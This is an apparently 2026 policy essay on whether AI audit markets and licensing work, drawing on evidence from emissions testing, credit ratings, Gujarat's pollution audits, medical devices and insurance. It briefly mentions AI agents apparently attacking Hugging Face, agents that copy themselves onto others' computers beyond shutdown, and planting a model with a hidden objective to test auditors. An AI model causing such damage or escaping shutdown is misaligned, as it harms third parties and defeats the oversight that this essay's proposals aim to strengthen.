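New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions. Drivers want their cars to pass, and garages want drivers to come back for repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 of these garages from 2007 to 2010. A driver whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not attract drivers by charging less.

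Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by an average of 0.089 percentage points, after adjusting for the cars' make, model, age and mileage. Only about 7 per cent of cars failed, so one more rival turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until about the fifth or sixth rival.

Several other results suggest that leniency was the cause. Nearby rivals made no difference to stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and had no customers to lose. Rivals also made almost no difference to newer cars, whose tests were harder to rig. New stations, which had few regular customers, responded to rivals more strongly than established ones. But stations choose where to open, so Bennett and colleagues do not treat the result as definite proof that competition caused the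 leniency.

The effect of nearby rivals is also small compared with the total amount of cheating. If no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles, about 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years, only 2 per cent of all failures. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier estimates that stations in California, Mexico and New York fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier estimates concern an older test that was easier to rig, and drivers can travel further than 0.2 miles to find a lenient station. Still, reducing the density of stations would probably have left most of the cheating in place.

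Licensing did not prevent it either. Every station could lose its licence, and in 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 checks, some undercover. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, together equal to about 1.5 per cent of the stations in the study.

### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to default. The borrower usually pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the American market, but a third agency, Fitch, grew quickly from the late 1990s. Its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

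*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which Fitch grew at different rates. Its average share of ratings rose from 17 to 42 per cent in property but hardly changed in air, sea and road transport. Where Fitch's share grew more, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became a worse guide to bond prices and default. In one analysis, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safe when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

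Becker and Milbourn think this happened because competition reduced the agencies' future profits, which gave them less reason to protect their reputations. This is Klein and Leffler's argument about rent, applied to a service whose customers prefer favorable ratings. Many bonds run for ten or twenty years, so investors can take a long time to find out that a rating was wrong. Shopping for a lenient agency is probably not the explanation, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate almost every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the borrower pays.

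Other researchers have questioned the result. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, also used Fitch's market share, but found no relation between it and the level of ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers government ratings from 2000 to 2016, reports that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings.

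Becker and Milbourn themselves mention two cases in which competition seems to have helped. Ratings of insurance companies became more informative when Standard & Poor's entered a market that had had a single rater. Competition also improved the work of stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use their forecasts, and whose short-term forecasts can soon be checked. An AI auditor that a developer hires to assess the risk of a catastrophe is more like a rating agency, because the company it assesses pays it and its predictions can't be checked quickly.

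Competition may also do less harm if auditors specialise. In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) found that a market with many small firms is not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by finding a niche. An auditor recognised as the leading expert on biological weapons may not need to win clients by being lenient.

### What changed when Gujarat's factories stopped choosing their auditors

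The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories must hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The rules were strict on paper. The state had to certify auditors, and each four-person team needed specific degrees and had to pass a new review every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification.

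But the factories chose and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although proper measurements cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably didn't take all the readings they reported. According to a summary of the research, auditors in one comparison reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, when 59 per cent actually did.

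Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to try a different system. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and left one group under the old rules. For the other group they made four changes over two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the auditor reported.
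- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant's pollution was within a limit. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the plants then cut their pollution by 28 per cent. Most of the cut came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties once the regulator could believe the reports.

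The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test them separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. For instance, paying auditors a flat fee from a pool would not stop a plant from choosing a lenient auditor, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of an honest audit.

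There is some weaker evidence about two of the parts. Accuracy pay probably had an effect of its own, because reported pollution jumped under the new system at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, but not at the plants under the old rules. Something else could have changed at the same time, though. Rechecks may also have helped by themselves. Late in the study, the engineers checked some plants under the old rules too, and auditors who had recently been through such a check seemed to report more accurately at those plants.

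The experiment largely rules out the possibility that the new system worked by attracting more honest firms. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants that had not chosen or paid them. The researchers also did not need to limit the number of auditors. The study's plants used 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second.

Some auditors did perform well under the old system. In a companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors seemed to earn more, though the estimates were imprecise, and that plants that hired them received fewer costly penalties. A good reputation therefore had some value, but not enough to make auditors honest across the whole market.

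Gujarat has assigned auditors at random statewide since 2015, using software that gives neither the auditor nor the regulator a choice. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that combine a certification exam with random assignment. But the rules also refer to audits that a project's owner assigns, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. An AI law with a similar ambiguity might let developers keep choosing their own auditors.

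### Auditors too few to lose

If competition encourages leniency, a government might prefer only a few large auditors with valuable reputations. The accounting industry shows the drawbacks. In 2001 five firms audited almost all of America's largest companies. One of them, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which collapsed that December after hiding huge debts. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm did not recover.

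Andersen had a great deal to lose and only four large rivals, but that did not keep it honest. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, well under 1 per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue, but the partners who handled the account depended on Enron much more than the firm did. The risk of losing a valuable licence may therefore not deter the people in a firm who decide what to report.

The firms that remained became known as the Big Four. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office reported that they audited 98 per cent of American public companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. A large company may have fewer than four to choose from, because a firm that designed its accounting systems can't independently audit them. The office did not think the harm from this concentration called for immediate action.

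Having so few firms makes each one harder to punish. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four, admitted helping wealthy clients evade billions of dollars in tax. Prosecutors accepted a payment of $456 million and promises of reform instead of taking the firm to trial. A conviction could have left the largest companies with only three auditors to choose from. Regulators can impose milder penalties. After the German payments company Wirecard collapsed, Germany's audit regulator fined EY, another of the four, and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. EY could keep its existing clients, so they did not all need a new auditor at once.

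Europe's experience with medical devices shows how a scandal can make auditors scarce. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and about 300,000 women worldwide had received its implants by the time the fraud came to light in 2010. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a private German auditor, which approved its quality system. TÜV Rheinland's inspectors announced their visits in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone.

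The European Union responded by encouraging unannounced visits and making it harder for such bodies to qualify. The number approved for medical devices fell from about 80 to fewer than 60 within a few years. A stricter regulation then made all of them apply again, and only about 20 had qualified when it took effect in May 2021. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules and received 1,990 certificates.

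In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates for many existing devices, so devices approved under the old, weaker rules stayed on sale for years longer than planned. The shortage of auditors was one cause, but the new rules also demanded more evidence about each device, and many applications were incomplete. The number of approved auditors later recovered to about 50. Some of those that dropped out may have deserved to, but an AI law that raised standards as suddenly could leave developers with the same choice between stopping work and getting an extension.

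### Hiring software in New York City

New York City, by contrast, requires audits but does not license auditors. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose job candidates must have had the tools independently audited for racial and sex bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for these summaries on the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18. Outsiders can't tell why the other employers posted none. Those employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because some may not have used such software, and the law gives employers a good deal of discretion to decide that their tools are not covered. An employer with an embarrassing result could also use that discretion to avoid publishing it.

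For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the system and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and software makers, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. A licence could have settled who was qualified, but it would not have made employers hire an auditor or hand over their data.

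Weak enforcement further reduced New York City employers' incentive to hire auditors. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's own staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Because most employers had so little reason to hire an auditor, the city's experience provides little evidence about whether more auditors would have helped.

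### Paying auditors to find problems

A government could try to make auditors strict by paying them for every violation they find. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) explain in *Both Eyes Open* why this could fail. In their model of a market like the one Hadfield and Clark proposed, developers and private regulators gradually copy whichever strategy has earned the most.

But developers adjust their behavior to their auditors. Suppose a thorough audit costs $4 million more than a superficial one, and developers behave well under thorough auditors but cut corners under superficial ones. A thorough auditor then finds no violations because its clients commit none, while a superficial auditor misses the violations its clients commit. Neither earns a bounty, and the superficial auditor spends $4 million less.

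Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors regardless of what they find, unless the government discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Suppose the payment is $20 million and a thorough audit costs an extra $4 million, leaving the auditor with $16 million. If the government discovers half of all missed violations, a superficial auditor can expect only $10 million, so a thorough audit is more profitable. But if the government discovers only one in ten, the superficial auditor can expect $18 million. In this example, a thorough audit is more profitable only if the government discovers more than a fifth of missed violations.

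The accuracy pay in Gujarat worked similarly, since auditors earned more when their readings matched the engineers', whether or not the plant was polluting. *Both Eyes Open* presents a theoretical model and has no data on real AI auditors. But its warning applies to anyone who judges auditors by the number of faults they report, because the best auditor's clients may have the fewest faults.

### A handful of developers and fewer auditors

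An AI audit market might have five large clients and three auditors. The table shows what would happen with different numbers of equal-sized auditors, using the earlier example of a dangerous model that each auditor has a 20 per cent chance of approving.

| Number of auditors | Chance of approval if the developer shops around | Chance of approval if assignment is random | Capacity lost if one auditor closes |
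|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| 2 | 36% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 49% | 20% | 33% |
| 5 | 67% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 20% | 10% |

When developers choose their own auditors, licensing more auditors makes it easier to find a lenient one but also makes each auditor easier to replace. Random assignment removes that conflict, so a regulator could license every competent applicant without giving developers more chances to shop for a lenient one. Results in practice would be less tidy, because auditors trained in the same methods may all miss the same flaw.

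Having few developers also makes each client more important to its auditor. If three auditors divide five clients as evenly as possible and every client pays the same fee, one auditor gets all its income from a single developer, and the other two get half their income from each of their clients. Losing a client would hurt any of them far more than losing Enron would have hurt Andersen. Paying auditors from a pool would therefore help more in AI than in accounting, as long as the developers that fund the pool can't cut it off when they dislike a report.

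Random assignment also works less well in a small market. With three auditors, a developer has a one-in-three chance of getting the same one two years running. If one of the three is ineligible because it used to advise the developer, and another has no staff free, only one is left to choose. A developer may need an auditor with particular skills, such as knowledge of biological weapons. A regulator could choose at random among auditors with those skills, but for some risks there might be only one.

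AI audits would also be harder to recheck than pollution readings. Auditors in Gujarat filed more than 13,000 readings over the two years, and engineers could repeat a reading with the same equipment. If five AI developers each have one audit a year, rechecking 20 per cent means rechecking one a year. An auditor that misses half of all serious faults would have a one-in-eight chance of passing three rechecks in a row, even if every audit involved one such fault. A regulator would therefore have to recheck most audits. If each recheck cost $5 million, rechecking all five would cost $25 million a year, which is little compared with what the leading developers spend.

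There is also no direct measure of how dangerous a model is, so two competent teams may honestly disagree. Duflo and colleagues mention the theoretical solution of secretly changing something to see whether the auditor reports it. A regulator could arrange for a developer to add a fake unauthorised transfer of model weights to its records, or to give the auditor a model with a hidden objective, as in a practical exam for licence applicants. This would test whether auditors look carefully and report what they find.

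### Ratings, random assignment and a clearinghouse

Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators, and that highly rated ones could be assigned to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggests exploring a licence for evaluators and paying them from public money or a common industry fund. Evaluators would be free to publish most of their criticisms of a developer, but not confidential information.

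Its example of a rating criterion is the rigour of an evaluator's public reasoning. Readers can judge that without seeing secrets, but a well-argued report may still be wrong. Ratings based on rechecks or planted faults would be closer to what worked in Gujarat. Ratings could also make auditors scarce, since an evaluator that alone earns a high rating will get all the high-stakes work. Anthropic would like the government eventually to be able to do these evaluations itself, which would give the government an alternative if private evaluators were too few or too lenient.

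The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a more complete plan, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from the industry and assign auditors to audits. The fees would also help new auditors enter the market. The plan combines two of the changes made in Gujarat with a test of competence, and is meant to avoid the shortage that followed Europe's stricter rules for medical devices.

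The main weakness is that the fees would be voluntary. A developer that expected a harsh audit could stay out and hire its own auditor, much as New York employers could decide that the audit law did not cover them. If five developers each paid $10 million a year and two left, the clearinghouse would lose $20 million of its $50 million in annual fees, so it might be tempted to keep developers happy. Congress could prevent this by accepting only audits that the clearinghouse had assigned, but that would make the fee mandatory.

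The Federation of American Scientists prefers supervised private auditors partly because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to leave federal agencies less independent of politicians. But the clearinghouse would also be under direct government oversight. An administration could punish a company by sending it an unusually hostile auditor, unless the clearinghouse assigned auditors by a public random draw that nobody could override, like Gujarat's software.

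### Does the number matter less than the choice?

Who chooses and pays auditors seems to matter more than how many there are. In New York's garages, nearby competition explained only a small part of the likely cheating. In credit ratings, researchers disagree about whether competition did any harm. Gujarat's auditors became far more truthful without any limit on their number, and some firms were honest at one plant but not at another. The Gujarat result is the only one of these from a randomised experiment, but it concerned pollution, which is much easier to measure than the risk of an AI catastrophe.

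A minimum number of auditors is still necessary. Random assignment requires several eligible auditors, and a threat to revoke a licence works only if another auditor can take over the work. Above that minimum, extra auditors are mostly useful if developers can't choose among them, and may be harmful if they can. Most of the 2026 proposals for AI audits test the auditor's competence or independence but still let the developer hire the auditor. Gujarat had a similar system before the experiment, with certification, workload limits and compulsory rotation, and its auditors still reported polluting factories as clean.

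## Can the public be protected without limiting the number of providers?

A government can try to protect people from careless AI developers without limiting their number. It could make developers pay for the harm they cause, make them buy insurance, offer legal protection to those that accept inspection, or license everyone who meets a standard. The table compares these options on four criteria.

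| Option | Does it screen out incompetence? | Does it cover external harm? | Does it leave entry open? | Does it act before harm occurs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Only by bankrupting careless developers afterwards | Up to what the developer can pay | Yes | Only through fear of lawsuits |
| Compulsory insurance | If insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones | Up to the limit of the policy | Only if insurers will sell cover | Yes, for harm that insurers would have to pay for |
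| Voluntary certification with legal protection | Only among those who join | Less than liability does when customers misuse a model | Yes | Yes, among those who join |
| Licence with no cap | If the test is good | It may prevent harm but pays no victims | To anyone who can afford to meet the standard | Yes |

### Making developers pay for harm

The Trump administration prefers liability. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Under this approach, nobody needs permission to build a model, and both customers and third parties can sue. But few precedents establish who must pay when an AI agent does damage or how careful a developer has to be.

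Hugging Face's experience shows how much this uncertainty matters. After the July attack, it asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million in computing power for community defences, but it had no contract to back up the request. OpenAI had not agreed by early September (Allen, 2026, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). In October a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

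Clearer law would not help victims of a developer that can't pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which companies could survive a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors for more money.

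### How insurance could make developers careful

Suppose a developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of doing $5 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $40 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent. The precaution prevents $75 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But if the developer has only $500 million to lose, the precaution saves it $7.5 million a year, so it won't buy it.

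Now suppose the law makes the developer buy $5 billion of insurance. An insurer that only breaks even would charge $100 million a year without the precaution and $25 million with it. After paying for the precaution, the developer would still save $35 million a year.

The insurer must be able to check whether the developer took the precaution. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, insurance makes the problem worse, because the developer no longer risks even its own $500 million. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concludes that insurance reduces harm only if insurers' inspections, conditions and pricing reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it.

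Weil (2026) proposes in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that insurers do the job the FRONTIER Act gives to licensed auditors. An insurer that approves a dangerous developer has to pay the resulting claims, so it has a stronger reason than an auditor to judge the risk correctly. Each policy would cover the whole company, and the insurer would reassess the risk before a major change, such as publishing a model's weights. Officials would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, but would not have to judge the models themselves.

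Weil's best historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because they needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Allen summarises a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and arguably financed criminals by reimbursing ransoms. At least until claims arrive, insurers competing for clients can therefore be as lenient as auditors.

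### Will insurers cover AI?

In 2025 and 2026 many insurers tried to avoid AI risks instead of pricing them. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that remove generative AI from business liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. More than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, and state officials have approved over 80 per cent of such requests, according to Allen.

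Some insurers may never use the exclusions. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use them. In October, the head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

These clauses mostly affect businesses that use AI, but developers also struggle to get enough cover. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, although Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that sources disputed the figure. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits.

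Insurers are wary partly because many claims could arrive together. They can insure 10,000 shops against fire because the shops rarely burn down on the same day. If 10,000 companies use the same AI model, one fault could lead to 10,000 claims at once.

If the law required insurance that nobody would sell, it would in effect ban AI development. Congress could avoid this by covering part of the largest losses, as it does for terrorism, though taxpayers would then bear some of the risk. Trout instead favours a single specialised insurer for catastrophes, ideally a mutual, owned by the companies it covers. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist argue that such an insurer would enforce standards and review incidents because the developers' own money would be at stake. But newcomers would have to buy cover from an insurer owned by their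 competitors, which could keep them out as effectively as a guild unless the law made it admit them on fair terms.

### What nuclear power shows

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the usual model for insuring against a catastrophe. It capped how much the owner of an American nuclear plant could owe after an accident, which helped attract private investment, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Owners now buy $500 million of private insurance for harm to outsiders. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). With 95 reactors, the insurance and shared payments could cover about $15.5 billion.

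The pool gives victims access to far more money than one owner might have. But the cap leaves victims or taxpayers to bear any larger loss, and owners have no financial reason to worry about harm above it. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, all from the first layer, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*, so the accident did not test the pool.

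*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed a similar system for AI, in which developers would have to carry insurance and would be liable, up to a cap, even if they had been careful. A proposal in Lawfare would make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them caused but could not pay for. This would give them a reason to monitor one another, but also a reason to oppose newcomers. If five developers had to provide a $15 billion pool, each could owe $3 billion for a rival's mistake, and a start-up might be unable to pay its share.

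Allen thinks the nuclear model fits AI poorly. There are few reactors, their locations are known, one regulator oversees them, and an accident happens at a single site. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that people may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident".

Nuclear plants also need a federal licence, so Price-Anderson shows how insurance can supplement licensing, but not that it can replace it. Trout's 2024 paper likewise describes liability and insurance as no substitute for regulation.

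### Legal protection for developers that volunteer

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes rewarding developers for accepting inspection. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit their clients every year. It could license any number of these bodies, and no developer would have to join. If a customer of a certified developer misused a model, the victims could not sue the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

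The protection would not apply to harm from a developer's own use of its models, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI. Ball argues that AI companies should not have to pay for everything their customers do, just as telephone companies do not have to compensate victims of phone fraud. Ball also says that only about half the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims, and courts can award very different amounts for similar harms.

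Weil objects that legal protection gives developers a reason to do only what certification requires, when they would otherwise look for any cost-effective way to reduce risk. Suppose a $2 million filter would prevent $10 million of expected harm from fraud, but the certification standard doesn't require it. A developer that victims could sue successfully would buy the filter, while a certified developer could skip it and save the $2 million.

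Ball would reply that private bodies can update their standards faster than courts can settle what counts as reasonable care. If a body ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and all its clients would lose their protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid lenient certifiers. But if one body certified most of the industry, the commission might hesitate to punish so many companies at once.

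Ball also suggests limiting the protection to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million of property damage. This would remove the threat of lawsuits where it works best, since developers can usually pay the damages, and keep it for disasters that could bankrupt them. Under another of Ball's variants, courts would presume that a certified developer had been careful, but victims could try to prove otherwise. This would do less to weaken the incentive to take care.

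Connecticut has enacted a limited version of the idea, in which certification will help a company in court but not fully protect it. However, Weil reports that the state may approve at most five certifiers during its pilot. Unlike Ball's plan, Connecticut's sets a cap, which could exclude a sixth certifier even if it were better than the other five.

### Can a licence avoid creating rent?

Unlike voluntary certification, licensing lets a regulator check every developer it covers. Several design choices can reduce the extra profit that licence holders earn from restricted competition, though each leaves some problems unsolved.

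An open standard licenses everyone who qualifies. This removes the extra profit that providers earn when a cap limits their number, but they must still pay to meet the standard. Developers could also shop for a lenient auditor unless someone else assigns auditors.

If officials limit the number of licences, they could auction them or charge a fee close to the extra profit that licence holders make from limited competition. That money would then go to the public, though customers would still pay high prices. A fee that only covers the regulator's costs would leave most of the extra profit with the licence holders. The highest bidder may not be the safest, so only developers that have passed the safety test should be able to bid.

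Time limits would make licences less valuable to their holders. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a licence that earns $300 million a year is worth $6 billion if it lasts forever but about $1.3 billion if it lasts five years. The holder of a five-year licence would therefore have less reason to resist reform. But it would also lose less by misbehaving, especially near the end of the five years. Renewing licences for firms that pass a new test would reduce this problem, as long as renewal did not become a formality.

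Reviewing a fixed licensing threshold every two years could stop it from gradually reaching small firms, but would also give large companies a regular opportunity to lobby for changes that suit them. Officials should be able to lower the threshold as well as raise it.

A public laboratory could provide free evaluations and security tests to small firms. These account for $8 million of the $20 million annual compliance cost estimated earlier. For a start-up that spends $30 million a year, free testing would reduce the compliance cost from 67 to 40 per cent of its budget. The start-up would still have to hire safety staff and might have to wait for testing. The laboratory would also be an attractive target for thieves if it held several companies' unreleased models.

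**Appeals.** A right to appeal to a court makes it harder for officials to favour friends or punish critics, because they have to justify their decisions to a judge. But a start-up may run out of money before it wins, so it would also need a deadline for the regulator's decision and a quick hearing.

### When nobody can pay and nobody can undo the harm

Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. American property and casualty insurers together have only about $1.1 trillion to absorb unexpected losses, according to Trout. If an AI model helped someone start a similar pandemic, neither the developer nor its insurers could compensate the victims. Premiums would not fully reflect the danger either, because an insurer that would go bankrupt after losing $50 billion has no reason to charge for harm beyond that.

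Two proposals would extend the reach of liability and insurance. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. Weil would have courts award extra damages after near misses. Suppose a type of carelessness leads to 100 near misses for every $1 trillion disaster. If courts awarded $10 billion for each near miss, careless developers would pay $1 trillion on average before the disaster, in amounts the largest companies could afford. But nobody knows the ratio, and the disaster might come before the near misses.

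Even a very large danger might be manageable if developers could stop it in time. They can withdraw an online service within hours, but they can't recall published model weights or reliably shut down an agent that has copied itself onto other people's computers. In those cases, a court, insurer or certifier could act too late to prevent the harm.

Rules that fall short of a licence can still help protect the public. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. A Senate draft would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That power would be useful only if officials learned of the danger in time.

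The strongest argument for requiring permission in advance is that some harm may be too large for anyone to pay for and too fast to correct. Requiring permission will not prevent such harm if the tests miss the danger or the developer is beyond the government's reach. The argument applies only to steps that could cause a disaster of this kind, such as publishing the weights of a model that could help someone start a pandemic, and it does not require a cap on the number of developers. A regulator could let 50 companies release models that pass its tests and stop one company whose model fails.
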